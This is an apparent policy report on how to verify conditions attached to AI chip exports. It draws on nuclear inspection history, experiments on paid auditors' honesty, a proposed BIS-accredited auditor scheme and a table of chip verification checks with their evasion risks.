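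India accepted inspections on narrower grounds. In its 1963 agreement with the United States on the Tarapur power station, India stated that it was accepting controls on the equipment because the station would run only on American fuel. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor. In 1978 Congress required recipients of American nuclear exports to open all their nuclear sites to the IAEA, including those built without American help. India refused, and France took over the fuel supply in 1982, so the United States lost the fuel sales and gained no additional inspections.

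### Euratom and self-inspection

In 1958 six western European countries set up Euratom, a nuclear community whose inspectors had the right to access the places, data and people dealing with nuclear material at any time. The United States, which favoured European integration, agreed that year to let Euratom inspect American-supplied material in its member states. American officials could consult Euratom and exchange visits to satisfy themselves that the system worked.

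Critics called this self-inspection. The Soviet Union was the most hostile, because West Germany's allies would be vouching for West Germany. The dispute grew in the 1960s, when the proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was going to require countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. West Germany and Italy saw no need for a second set of inspectors on top of Euratom's. They feared that IAEA staff from the Soviet bloc or from competing countries would steal industrial secrets, and they resented a burden that the nuclear powers didn't share.

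Several concessions persuaded them. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. Wolf Häfele's group at Karlsruhe in West Germany worked on ways to track nuclear material with instruments at a few "strategic points" in a plant, so that inspectors would have less reason to go elsewhere in it. The IAEA's model agreement of 1971 limited routine inspections to such points and required the agency to protect commercial secrets.

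The treaty also let states negotiate with the IAEA as a group. Under an agreement signed in April 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA checked their findings by watching them work and taking its own measurements. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons ratified the treaty in May 1975.

Euratom's history partly supports using the recipient country's AI safety institute as the monitor. Washington trusted Euratom almost from the start, but countries with less reason to trust it accepted its work only once an outside body could verify it. Euratom was also more independent than a national institute would be, because its inspectors came from several countries. A Belgian inspector reporting on a German plant had less to fear from the German government than a German official would.

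### The American draft of March 2026

The closest thing to such a bargain for AI chips was a draft rule that the Commerce Department sent for review in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the rule would have required American permission for almost all AI chip exports, so allies would have needed permission too.

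The department never published the text, and press accounts of it differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Medium-sized buyers would have to disclose their business activities and might face on-site inspections by US authorities. At 200,000 chips, the host government would have to give security assurances, and approval would also require investment in American AI infrastructure. TrendForce, citing Reuters, instead reports that inspections would apply near 200,000 chips and government assurances would apply to companies seeking up to 100,000.

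The difference between the two accounts matters for the hypothetical recipient. Based on the performance figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), its 50,000 H100-class chips have about as much computing power as 15,000 of the newer chips, which makes it a medium-sized buyer. Under one account, American officials might have visited the site, while under the other, its government would have made a promise to Washington.

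Neither version took effect. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after notice of it appeared. An official said that it had always been a draft and that all discussions had been preliminary, according to BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed AI Chip Export Rule* (2026). Nobody explained the decision, so the withdrawal doesn't show that foreign governments had rejected inspectors.

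The known details of the draft suggest that Washington had other priorities for its bargaining power. Tom's Hardware reports that recent licences for the UAE had already required it to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models.

BIS's November rule again ties access to chips to cooperation, with less emphasis on visits. For chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS will consider how well the country controls its own exports and how far it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face measures such as import restrictions. If a data centre anywhere won't give a seller enough information about its customers, the seller must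 presume that the sale needs a licence until it has resolved the doubt, so a foreign company that keeps American officials out can still lose its chips by disclosing too little.

### What recipient governments have said

Malaysia has been the most forthcoming host government. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres that want American GPUs (the main type of AI chip) must follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He accepted that US authorities might carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks on some customers. But he said that Malaysia couldn't accuse anyone of re-exporting chips without seeing documents, and he wanted Washington to tell it which companies were buying the chips so that Malaysian authorities could monitor how they were used.

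Malaysia's planned law on data centres is closer to an offer of Malaysian inspectors than to an invitation for American ones. It would require data centres to disclose who runs them, where they are and how many GPUs they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Data centres would have to declare only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

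A host government's willingness to investigate can change quickly. On 12 November Johari said that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the local unit of the cloud company Megaspeed, over claims that it had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. BIS announced its rule on 16 November, and two days later CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating the unit. The scandal was growing anyway, so American pressure may not have caused the change. Even so, an exporting government would want to know whether a host's inspectors would stay as willing to investigate once the pressure eased.

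No statement found so far from a Gulf government, India or the European Union directly addresses American inspectors in AI data centres. Their other agreements give some idea of what they might accept.

In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and it secured a promise that no other country in the region would get better terms. It has also made commitments against chip diversion in return for easier trade. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, G42 keeps its approved status for only 270 days, after which it must become a "U.S. company" or apply again. A government that accepts those terms for its national champion might also accept foreign inspectors.

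India would probably be harder to persuade. In 2009 it agreed to let the United States check how it used American weapons, and opposition parties walked out of parliament over what they considered a surrender of sovereignty. The government could reportedly choose the time and place of the inspections, which made them easier to defend at home but much less useful for detecting violations.

The EU has argued that it shouldn't be under suspicion. When the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in January 2025, two European commissioners replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". By August the EU had said that it would buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and work to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, which Europeans would presumably enforce.

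### Secrets and the freedom to refuse

Governments have some reason to worry about secrets. An inspector in a data centre could learn how the operator cools and connects its servers, who its customers are and perhaps which ministries use it. The information may not belong to the recipient. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times says that most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that those who provide only the building and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

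Brazil raised a similar objection in 2004, when it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. It said they contained valuable Brazilian technology. The two sides agreed that inspectors could track the uranium going in and out while most of the machinery stayed behind panels. An inspector counting chips could work in much the same way, reading serial numbers and running a short calculation without seeing any customer's data.

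The usual reply to complaints about sovereignty is that nobody has to buy American chips. This is legally sound, because economic pressure, unlike force or the threat of it, generally does not make a treaty void. It is also fair to a buyer who knows the terms before spending any money.

A host government's consent is less convincing when the terms change after the investment has been made. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021 when the November rule gave operators already serving restricted Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a bad disruption could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The country could tolerate that loss, but the disruption could ruin a data-centre company, so the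 government had few alternatives when its second finance minister said "We will comply". Such consent is enough to make an inspection lawful, but the host may not be very helpful once the inspector arrives.

### From counting chips to examining models

A government that lets foreign inspectors count chips may still refuse to let them examine models. Beijing agreed to end-use visits but not even to reviews of approved companies, and India would not accept the wider inspections that Washington demanded after 1978. The IAEA also needed new consent for wider inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors more access, but each country had to agree separately, and some, including Brazil and Egypt, declined for decades.

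The new request would also be more intrusive. An inspector who counts 50,000 chips leaves with a list of serial numbers, while one who tests an unreleased model under condition (b) learns what a leading company, or perhaps an army, will soon be able to do. If the test requires a copy of the model, the inspector's government could end up with the model itself. Host governments would be most suspicious of inspectors whose government has its own AI companies to promote, as the United States does.

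An arrangement like Brazil's panels might help. The recipient could keep the model on its own machines and let the monitor send it questions and see only the answers. The monitor would still need to establish that it was questioning the version due for release, and this arrangement wouldn't let it interview the engineers. Condition (c) would be even harder to monitor, because checking when a company learned of an incident means reading its internal messages. Even a government that allowed inspectors to count chips might regard that as a foreign police investigation.

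An exporting government that wants this access should therefore ask for it before the first shipment, when the buyer needs the chips most, and specify what the monitor may see, copy and report. It may need more than one government to agree. If the invented data centre rents its chips to a French company, the host government can let inspectors into the building but can't waive France's objections to testing a French model.

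## Experiments on whether paid auditors report truthfully

A host government that would turn away an American official might let in a private auditor, especially a local firm. Companies are used to auditors looking at their accounts, factories and computer security. But the company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays its fee and receives its report. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor to check the servers.

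Suppose the owner of the invented data centre pays an auditor $300,000 a year. If the auditor reports that 500 chips are missing, it will probably lose the contract, and other data centres may hear about it and hire someone else. Even without a bribe, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients. But an auditor caught lying could lose its accreditation, so its incentive to report truthfully depends heavily on how likely it is to be caught.

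*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AI auditors may need a lab's continuing goodwill to get data or models for their own research. This would give them another reason to go easy on the lab, even if someone else paid the audit fee.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required many of its dirtier factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollutants, and report to both the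 factory and the regulator.

The safeguards were good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

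The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
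- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on its accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's and dividing by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings for that pollutant, a measure of how widely they varied. For sulphur dioxide the standard deviation was 108 parts per million, so an auditor who reported 36 where the college found 90 would score (36 − 90) / 108, or −0.5. The researchers averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two. An auditor therefore gained nothing by exaggerating pollution.

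Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the usual system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were just below it, at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit.

Across all the pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings met the limits, compared with nearly 85% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues treat this gap of 29 percentage points as the rate of false reports of compliance. Under the new system, the gap shrank to about five points, a fall of roughly 80%.

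Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories under the new rules. This suggests that the reform didn't merely attract more honest firms, but also led these firms to report more truthfully by removing the reward for lying.

### From honest reports to cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner water. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on honesty because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. The estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations if those factories' readings are capped at the 99th percentile, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to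 think the high readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

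Honest audits won't get chip recipients to test their models if BIS doesn't act on the auditors' reports, or acts years too late.

The experiment doesn't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all four. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although other things could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat measurements would make lying more profitable, and repeat measurements would do less good if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

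The regulator found the experiment persuasive enough to change its rules. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 included random allocation, a fixed fee and rechecks by experts. Auditors may not stay honest under such a scheme, though. The experiment ran for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks could start colluding with the auditors.

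### Who pays for factory audits

Gujarat's auditors worked for small local factories. Payment seems to have a much smaller effect on the larger audit firms that multinational brands use to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest firms doing such checks. Its auditors looked for breaches such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

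The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of any factory trait that doesn't change. They also adjusted for things that could change, such as the number of auditors, the year and how many times the factory had already been audited.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer (about 0.6) |
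| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (about 0.3) |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | About 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | About 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more (almost 0.5) |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | About 0.2 more, which could be chance |

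More experienced teams also reported more violations, but each extra year added less than the one before.

These are differences in what auditors reported, and nobody recounted the violations. A team with a returning auditor may report fewer because it has become too friendly with the managers, or because the factory has improved in ways the adjustments missed. The audit company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and the brand nearly always decided who would pay. That makes it less likely that bad factories were picking lenient auditors, but Short and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other explanations.

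An 8% difference is small next to the effect in Gujarat, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. The difference may be small because brands usually ordered the audits even when suppliers paid for them, so a supplier couldn't easily punish a strict auditor by hiring another. If so, it may be acceptable to make a chip recipient pay for its audits, provided it has no say in who carries them out.

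The weak result for unannounced visits is surprising, since notice gives a factory time to hide or fix violations. Perhaps managers can't fix low wages or a missing emergency exit in a few weeks. A chip recipient could set up dummy servers more quickly, so surprise may matter more in chip inspections.

An audit can also miss a fatal danger. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Karachi met a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

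### Breast implants and the limits of an announced visit

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone in place of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they were withdrawn in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. Throughout the fraud PIP held safety certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. PIP had chosen TÜV as its "notified body", a private organisation that a European government has approved to certify products.

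TÜV said its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Court of Justice of the European Union partly supported this view in February 2017, when it ruled that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They had to do whatever was necessary only once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

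But an auditor that does only what is required may never find that evidence. PIP bought far less approved gel than it needed for the implants it sold as properly made. TÜV's French subsidiary had said that it checked raw-material records. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) reports that France's highest civil court held in October 2018 that TÜV should therefore have investigated further, and might then have noticed the mismatch.

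The lawsuits show how little victims can rely on suing the auditor. A French court ordered TÜV to pay damages in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the highest court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court rejected the claims of all the women who received implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Other appeal courts reached very different conclusions that year, and the highest court was still ruling on the case in May 2023. The French criminal courts had recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud.

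Mezher (2017) noted in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices. The regulation adopted in April 2017 required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. It also generally barred lead auditors from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The conflict of interest remained because manufacturers could still choose their notified body.

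That may have been a reasonable choice, since PIP is only one case and doesn't show that TÜV overlooked anything to keep a client. TÜV may have been fooled. The case does show that a competent firm can make announced visits to a dishonest manufacturer for years and certify it every time.

### Rechecking an auditor at the data centre

Duflo and her colleagues could tell which auditors were lying because a second visitor could measure the same chimney. The three conditions on the invented licence differ greatly in whether anyone could repeat an auditor's measurement.

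Condition (a), that no chip leaves the site, is the easiest to check. Suppose 5% of the chips are missing and the auditor reports that all are there. A second team that picks 60 chips at random and has each run a short calculation has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). The recipient might say the missing chips had gone for repair or had disappeared since the audit. The team can check the first excuse against the repair company's records. The second might clear the auditor, but the recipient would still have broken its licence.

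There are also far fewer data centres of this size than factories in Gujarat, where the regulator oversees about 20,000, so BIS could recheck more than 20% of the data centres. Its officers might be more useful checking a sample of the auditors' work than trying to inspect every site themselves, as long as the host government let them in.

Condition (b) requires a dangerous-capability test before release. A second auditor can recheck some of the evidence by reviewing the paperwork and, if the recipient has kept the exact version of the model, repeating a standard test. Suppose the first auditor asks 500 questions about weapons and the model gives dangerous help on 10% of them. A second auditor who asks another 500 questions of the same kind could easily get 8% or 12% by chance. A result of 30% would be a reason to suspect the first auditor, or to ask whether both auditors tested the same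 model.

Repeating a test doesn't show whether it was a good test, though. Two honest experts can disagree about whether the questions were hard enough and whether the testers tried hard enough to get round the model's refusals. If a government paid auditors according to how closely their judgements matched a second expert's, the auditors would learn to guess what that expert was going to say.

A government might do better to test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A government could mix records of a model test with known faults in with the real records it gives an auditor, and see whether the auditor noticed the faults. This would catch incompetence and laziness but would be worse at catching favouritism, because the auditor has no client to protect in a made-up case unless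 a real recipient agrees to take part.

None of this helps with a model the auditor doesn't know about. A useful idea from the PIP case is to compare what went in with what came out. The 50,000 chips could complete about six training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the recipient's records explained only two-thirds of the computing the chips had done, the rest would be enough for two undeclared runs. The comparison works only if the recipient can't alter both sets of figures. A manufacturer can't easily change a gel supplier's invoice afterwards, but a data centre may write its own usage logs.

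Condition (c), on reporting serious incidents within 15 days, doesn't allow a repeat measurement, because the incident has already happened. A second auditor can only reread the same messages and interview the same engineers. If the recipient has deleted the messages, both auditors will probably agree that nothing happened. Complaints from customers or from the victims of an attack would be better evidence, because the recipient doesn't control them. There is also no good way to pay auditors for accuracy on this condition. A bonus for each late report discovered would encourage them to call minor faults serious, and the recipient could then fairly question their independence.

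### Who chooses the auditor instead

Anyone designing an accredited-auditor scheme for chip exports, or a law on AI audits, could copy the Gujarat rules fairly directly for condition (a). Recipients would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the auditor by lot. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also describes giving a lab no choice of auditor as a strong remedy.

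Assigning auditors by lottery requires enough qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can judge whether a test of an advanced AI model was any good. The people who can may own shares in AI companies or have worked for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that everybody else involved disclose theirs. It also suggests waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on selling other services to a client. These rules are sensible, but they would leave even fewer eligible auditors. If only three firms qualified, each would expect to audit the same recipients repeatedly and might hope to win other work from them.

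Some economists would expect auditors to be more honest in a market with a few well-known firms, since each has a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that reputation mattered even in Gujarat, but they doubt that it is enough to keep auditors honest without supervision, given the record of large American auditors and credit-rating agencies.

Sovereignty is also a concern here, though it wasn't in Gujarat, where the factories, auditors and regulator were all in the same state. If BIS picks the auditor, controls the fund and reads the reports, the auditor depends on the US government instead of the recipient. A host government could reasonably see that auditor as effectively an American inspector. In Switzerland, or a country with similar laws, the auditor might need the government's permission to do the work.

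The two governments could instead agree on a list of auditors and let a neutral body draw names from it. Each would probably want to veto firms it distrusted, as countries can veto individual nuclear inspectors. That would be manageable for counting chips, which many firms could learn to do, but a few vetoes on each side could leave nobody on the list to judge model tests.

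## A proposed scheme of accredited auditors and its estimated cost

BIS doesn't yet accredit anybody to audit chip exports. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (March 2026), Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that it should. Their plan concerns diversion, so it fits condition (a) of the invented licence, that no chip leaves the site. It would have to be extended to cover the two safety conditions.

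### How the scheme would work

Aarne and Grunewald point out that BIS is short of inspectors, with a single officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They cite an estimate that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Private firms could hire more inspectors as exports grew, without waiting for Congress to increase BIS's budget.

The scheme would run as follows:

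1. A firm applies to BIS for accreditation and submits a plan for its audits, which BIS must approve.
2. Anyone importing certain goods, such as AI chips, has to hire an accredited firm.
3. The firm checks that the goods are where they should be, mainly through random visits.
4. If it finds evidence of a violation, it reports to BIS, which decides what to do.
5. If the firm doesn't carry out its plan, BIS can penalise it.

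BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of each licence, or it could create a licence exception that lets buyers who hire an auditor get certain chips without a licence. The exception has probably become more attractive to buyers since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Holland & Knight report that the same rule covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

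Aarne and Grunewald would let the market decide who does the auditing. They suggest the Big Four accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, manufacturers, and new companies set up for the purpose. Manufacturers seem a poor choice, because a chipmaker would have to report customers it hoped to sell to again.

The importer would also choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors often reported false results. BIS's approval of the audit plan would stop auditors from winning clients by promising fewer visits, but not from writing lenient reports afterwards. BIS could instead assign auditors at random. That would weaken the competition that Aarne and Grunewald expect to bring down costs, though auditors paid a flat fee would still profit from keeping their own costs down.

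### Seventy inspections a month

Grunewald and Aarne estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if sites with more chips get more visits.

As a rough model, suppose that a site has the same chance, p, of a visit each month and that a visit always uncovers the diversion. The chance that the diversion goes undetected for six months is then (1 − p)^6. For that chance to be 5%, p must be 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%, which means a visit every two and a half months on average. A recipient that sold its chips would have about a 37% chance of going two months without a visit.

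If every site were the same size, 70 visits a month at these odds would cover about 178 sites with 5,600 chips each. The hypothetical data centre has about nine times as many chips as one of these sites.

The weak point is the assumption that a visit always uncovers the diversion. An inspector who counts the servers and looks closely at a few would notice an empty hall but would probably miss the sale of 500 chips out of 50,000. If a visit uncovered the diversion only half the time, the chance of detection within six months would fall from 95% to about 73%, and restoring it to 95% would take twice as many visits. Convincing dummy servers could reduce the chance further.

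Aarne and Grunewald estimate the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips. Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each would cost about $3,000. They calculate the total as 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip. At Burga's price of $25,000, the share would be 0.01%.

The hypothetical data centre has 50,000 chips, which cost about $1.25 billion. It would pay $125,000 a year if the auditors split the bill by number of chips. If they visited only often enough to give it the 39% monthly chance, it would have fewer than five visits a year and pay about $14,000.

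The proposal treats its cost estimate as an upper bound, because auditors would have a reason to invent cheaper methods. That seems optimistic, since host governments may keep inspectors waiting, and switching on servers to expose dummies takes longer than reading labels. Repeating one visit in five, as the Gujarat experiment did with its measurements, would add 168 visits and $500,000 a year per million chips. But even ten times the estimate would be only 0.05% of the chips' price on Aarne and Grunewald's figures, which recipients could easily afford.

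BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the scheme and six to 14 people to run it, although Aarne and Grunewald say these figures are highly uncertain. The staffing looks manageable, since Kessler has asked for 370 more enforcement positions. Aarne and Grunewald also think BIS can draw on its experience with validated end users, which involved much the same work.

A bigger worry is that BIS might not read the auditors' reports or act on them, because it often lost track of its own officers' work. BIS may improve, since critical findings like those of the June audit often lead agencies to tighten enforcement, says Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank.

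### What $3,000 buys

Assuming an inspector charges $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of work, with nothing left for travel. That is enough for a day at the data centre and some preparation and paperwork.

An inventory check fits into that time if it follows the procedure that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends. The company first sends the inspector its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the server racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will be present. At the site, the inspector compares a random sample of chips with the list, checks that the equipment works, looks for labels that someone has moved, and takes photographs marked with the time and place. The inspector should also check the identity of the people showing them round. The paper reports that, according to the Super Micro indictment, one defendant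 posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Judging a model test under condition (b) would take much longer. Suppose that two specialists spend three weeks reading the recipient's results, repeating some of the tests and interviewing the staff who ran them. At $200 an hour, their 240 hours would cost $48,000, as much as 16 inventory checks, and they would need computing power as well. At six large training runs a year, the annual bill for specialists could reach $288,000. (These rates and hours are guesses, and a thorough assessment might take months.)

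A $1 million assessment would still add only 0.08% to the cost of a $1.25 billion chip purchase. Aarne and Grunewald are therefore right that the importer can afford an auditor, and this is true for safety conditions too, although their figure of $3,000 is too low for those.

The timing of the visits is harder to carry over. Random visits suit a condition that the recipient must meet every day, because it never knows when the inspector will come. But condition (b) requires a test before each release, and a recipient could train, release and profit from an untested model between visits. The auditor would need advance notice of every release and some way to learn about releases that the recipient did not report.

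### Ten checks and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald also reviewed ten ways of verifying compliance with chip export rules, all of which they think could be introduced within about a year. They rated a check "high" if it would be hard to evade for three kinds of adversary: a well-funded state-backed organisation, a company buying through shell companies, and a broker set up to resell chips. A sophisticated actor could get round a "medium" check, and a moderately well-resourced one could defeat a "low" check alone. They say the ratings are their own judgement and don't come from experiments.

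| Check | Who could do it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trace chips through shipping documents | Auditor, exporter or BIS | Low |
| Visit the data centre | Auditor or BIS | High |
| Watch it through fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Direct a live video tour | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Demand that the owner send in chips chosen at random | Auditor or BIS chooses; US officials inspect | High |
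| Time a chip's replies to a trusted server | Chipmaker, with the exporter or owner | High |
| Make fuller KYC checks on buyers | Auditor or exporter | Medium |
| Audit the exporter's KYC checks | Auditor, with BIS reviewing | Medium |
| Compare a customer's declared use with its business | Auditor | Low |
| Audit how much computing each customer received | Cloud provider, reporting to an auditor or BIS | Medium |

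The three checks with high ratings all concern where the chips are. One would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The inspector would not have to travel, and the owner would find it difficult to comply if the chips had already gone abroad.

Avellar and Grunewald think this would be little trouble for owners, because data centres already replace broken chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the hypothetical data centre would replace about 225 chips a year, so demanding the 300 needed to detect a 1% loss would more than double the work. Demanding 60 would be easier on owners but would reliably reveal only losses of about 5% or more.

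A check can be rated "high" without being foolproof. Avellar and Grunewald give the timing method that rating, though they mention that someone could use unusually fast network links to make a distant chip appear close to the trusted server, or take control of the server itself.

AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre in good order. To check that the footage is real, an auditor could ask staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest placing each fixed camera in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it.

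Many of these checks need a reliable list of the chips that should be in the building. BIS knows from licence applications and export filings how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are at a site today, and its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Data centres approved as validated end users had to keep logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggested extending that duty to others, but the validated end-user programme has ended, so BIS would have to write the duty into licences or a new rule.

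The last two checks in the table concern end use, meaning what the chips are used for. An auditor might ask why a small biology laboratory was renting an enormous amount of computing power. Avellar and Grunewald think that auditors with local expertise should do this work, because foreign business records can be hard to obtain and customers can falsify the ones they hand over. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) similarly points out that, in export audits generally, buyers write their own end-use certificates, and one who plans to divert the goods won't admit it. A shell company with a plausible line of business could fool even a good auditor.

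For the other end-use check, a cloud provider would add up the computing each customer used and report the totals twice a year. An auditor who could trust those totals might discover an undeclared training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, but the hypothetical data centre could complete three such runs in the six months between reports.

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, this kind of audit was mostly a plan for the future because export rules didn't directly regulate renting computing power. The November rule does, and sellers must now obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers may start paying outside firms to examine those records whether or not BIS ever accredits auditors.

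None of the ten checks would establish whether a recipient had met condition (b) or (c). A company that bought chips to build a commercial chatbot, and honestly said so, would pass both end-use checks without testing the chatbot for dangerous capabilities. It could also keep quiet about a serious incident and still pass. Avellar and Grunewald weren't trying to solve that problem, although they suggest their methods could help monitor future international agreements on AI.

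### Independent tests of chips bound for China

American export rules already use private testers in one case. Under the January 2026 policy on sales of certain chips to China and Macau, an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control the laboratory, and the laboratory can't own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export except through its fee.

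The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. BIS announced that the tests would verify the product's "performance and security", but the specifications the rule lists are measures of processing, memory and connection speed.

The exporter still picks the laboratory and pays it. The rule sets qualifications for laboratories but no application process or examination, although BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, who passes it on to BIS. The rule doesn't require the laboratory to tell BIS about a failed test, and it doesn't forbid the exporter from trying another laboratory afterward.

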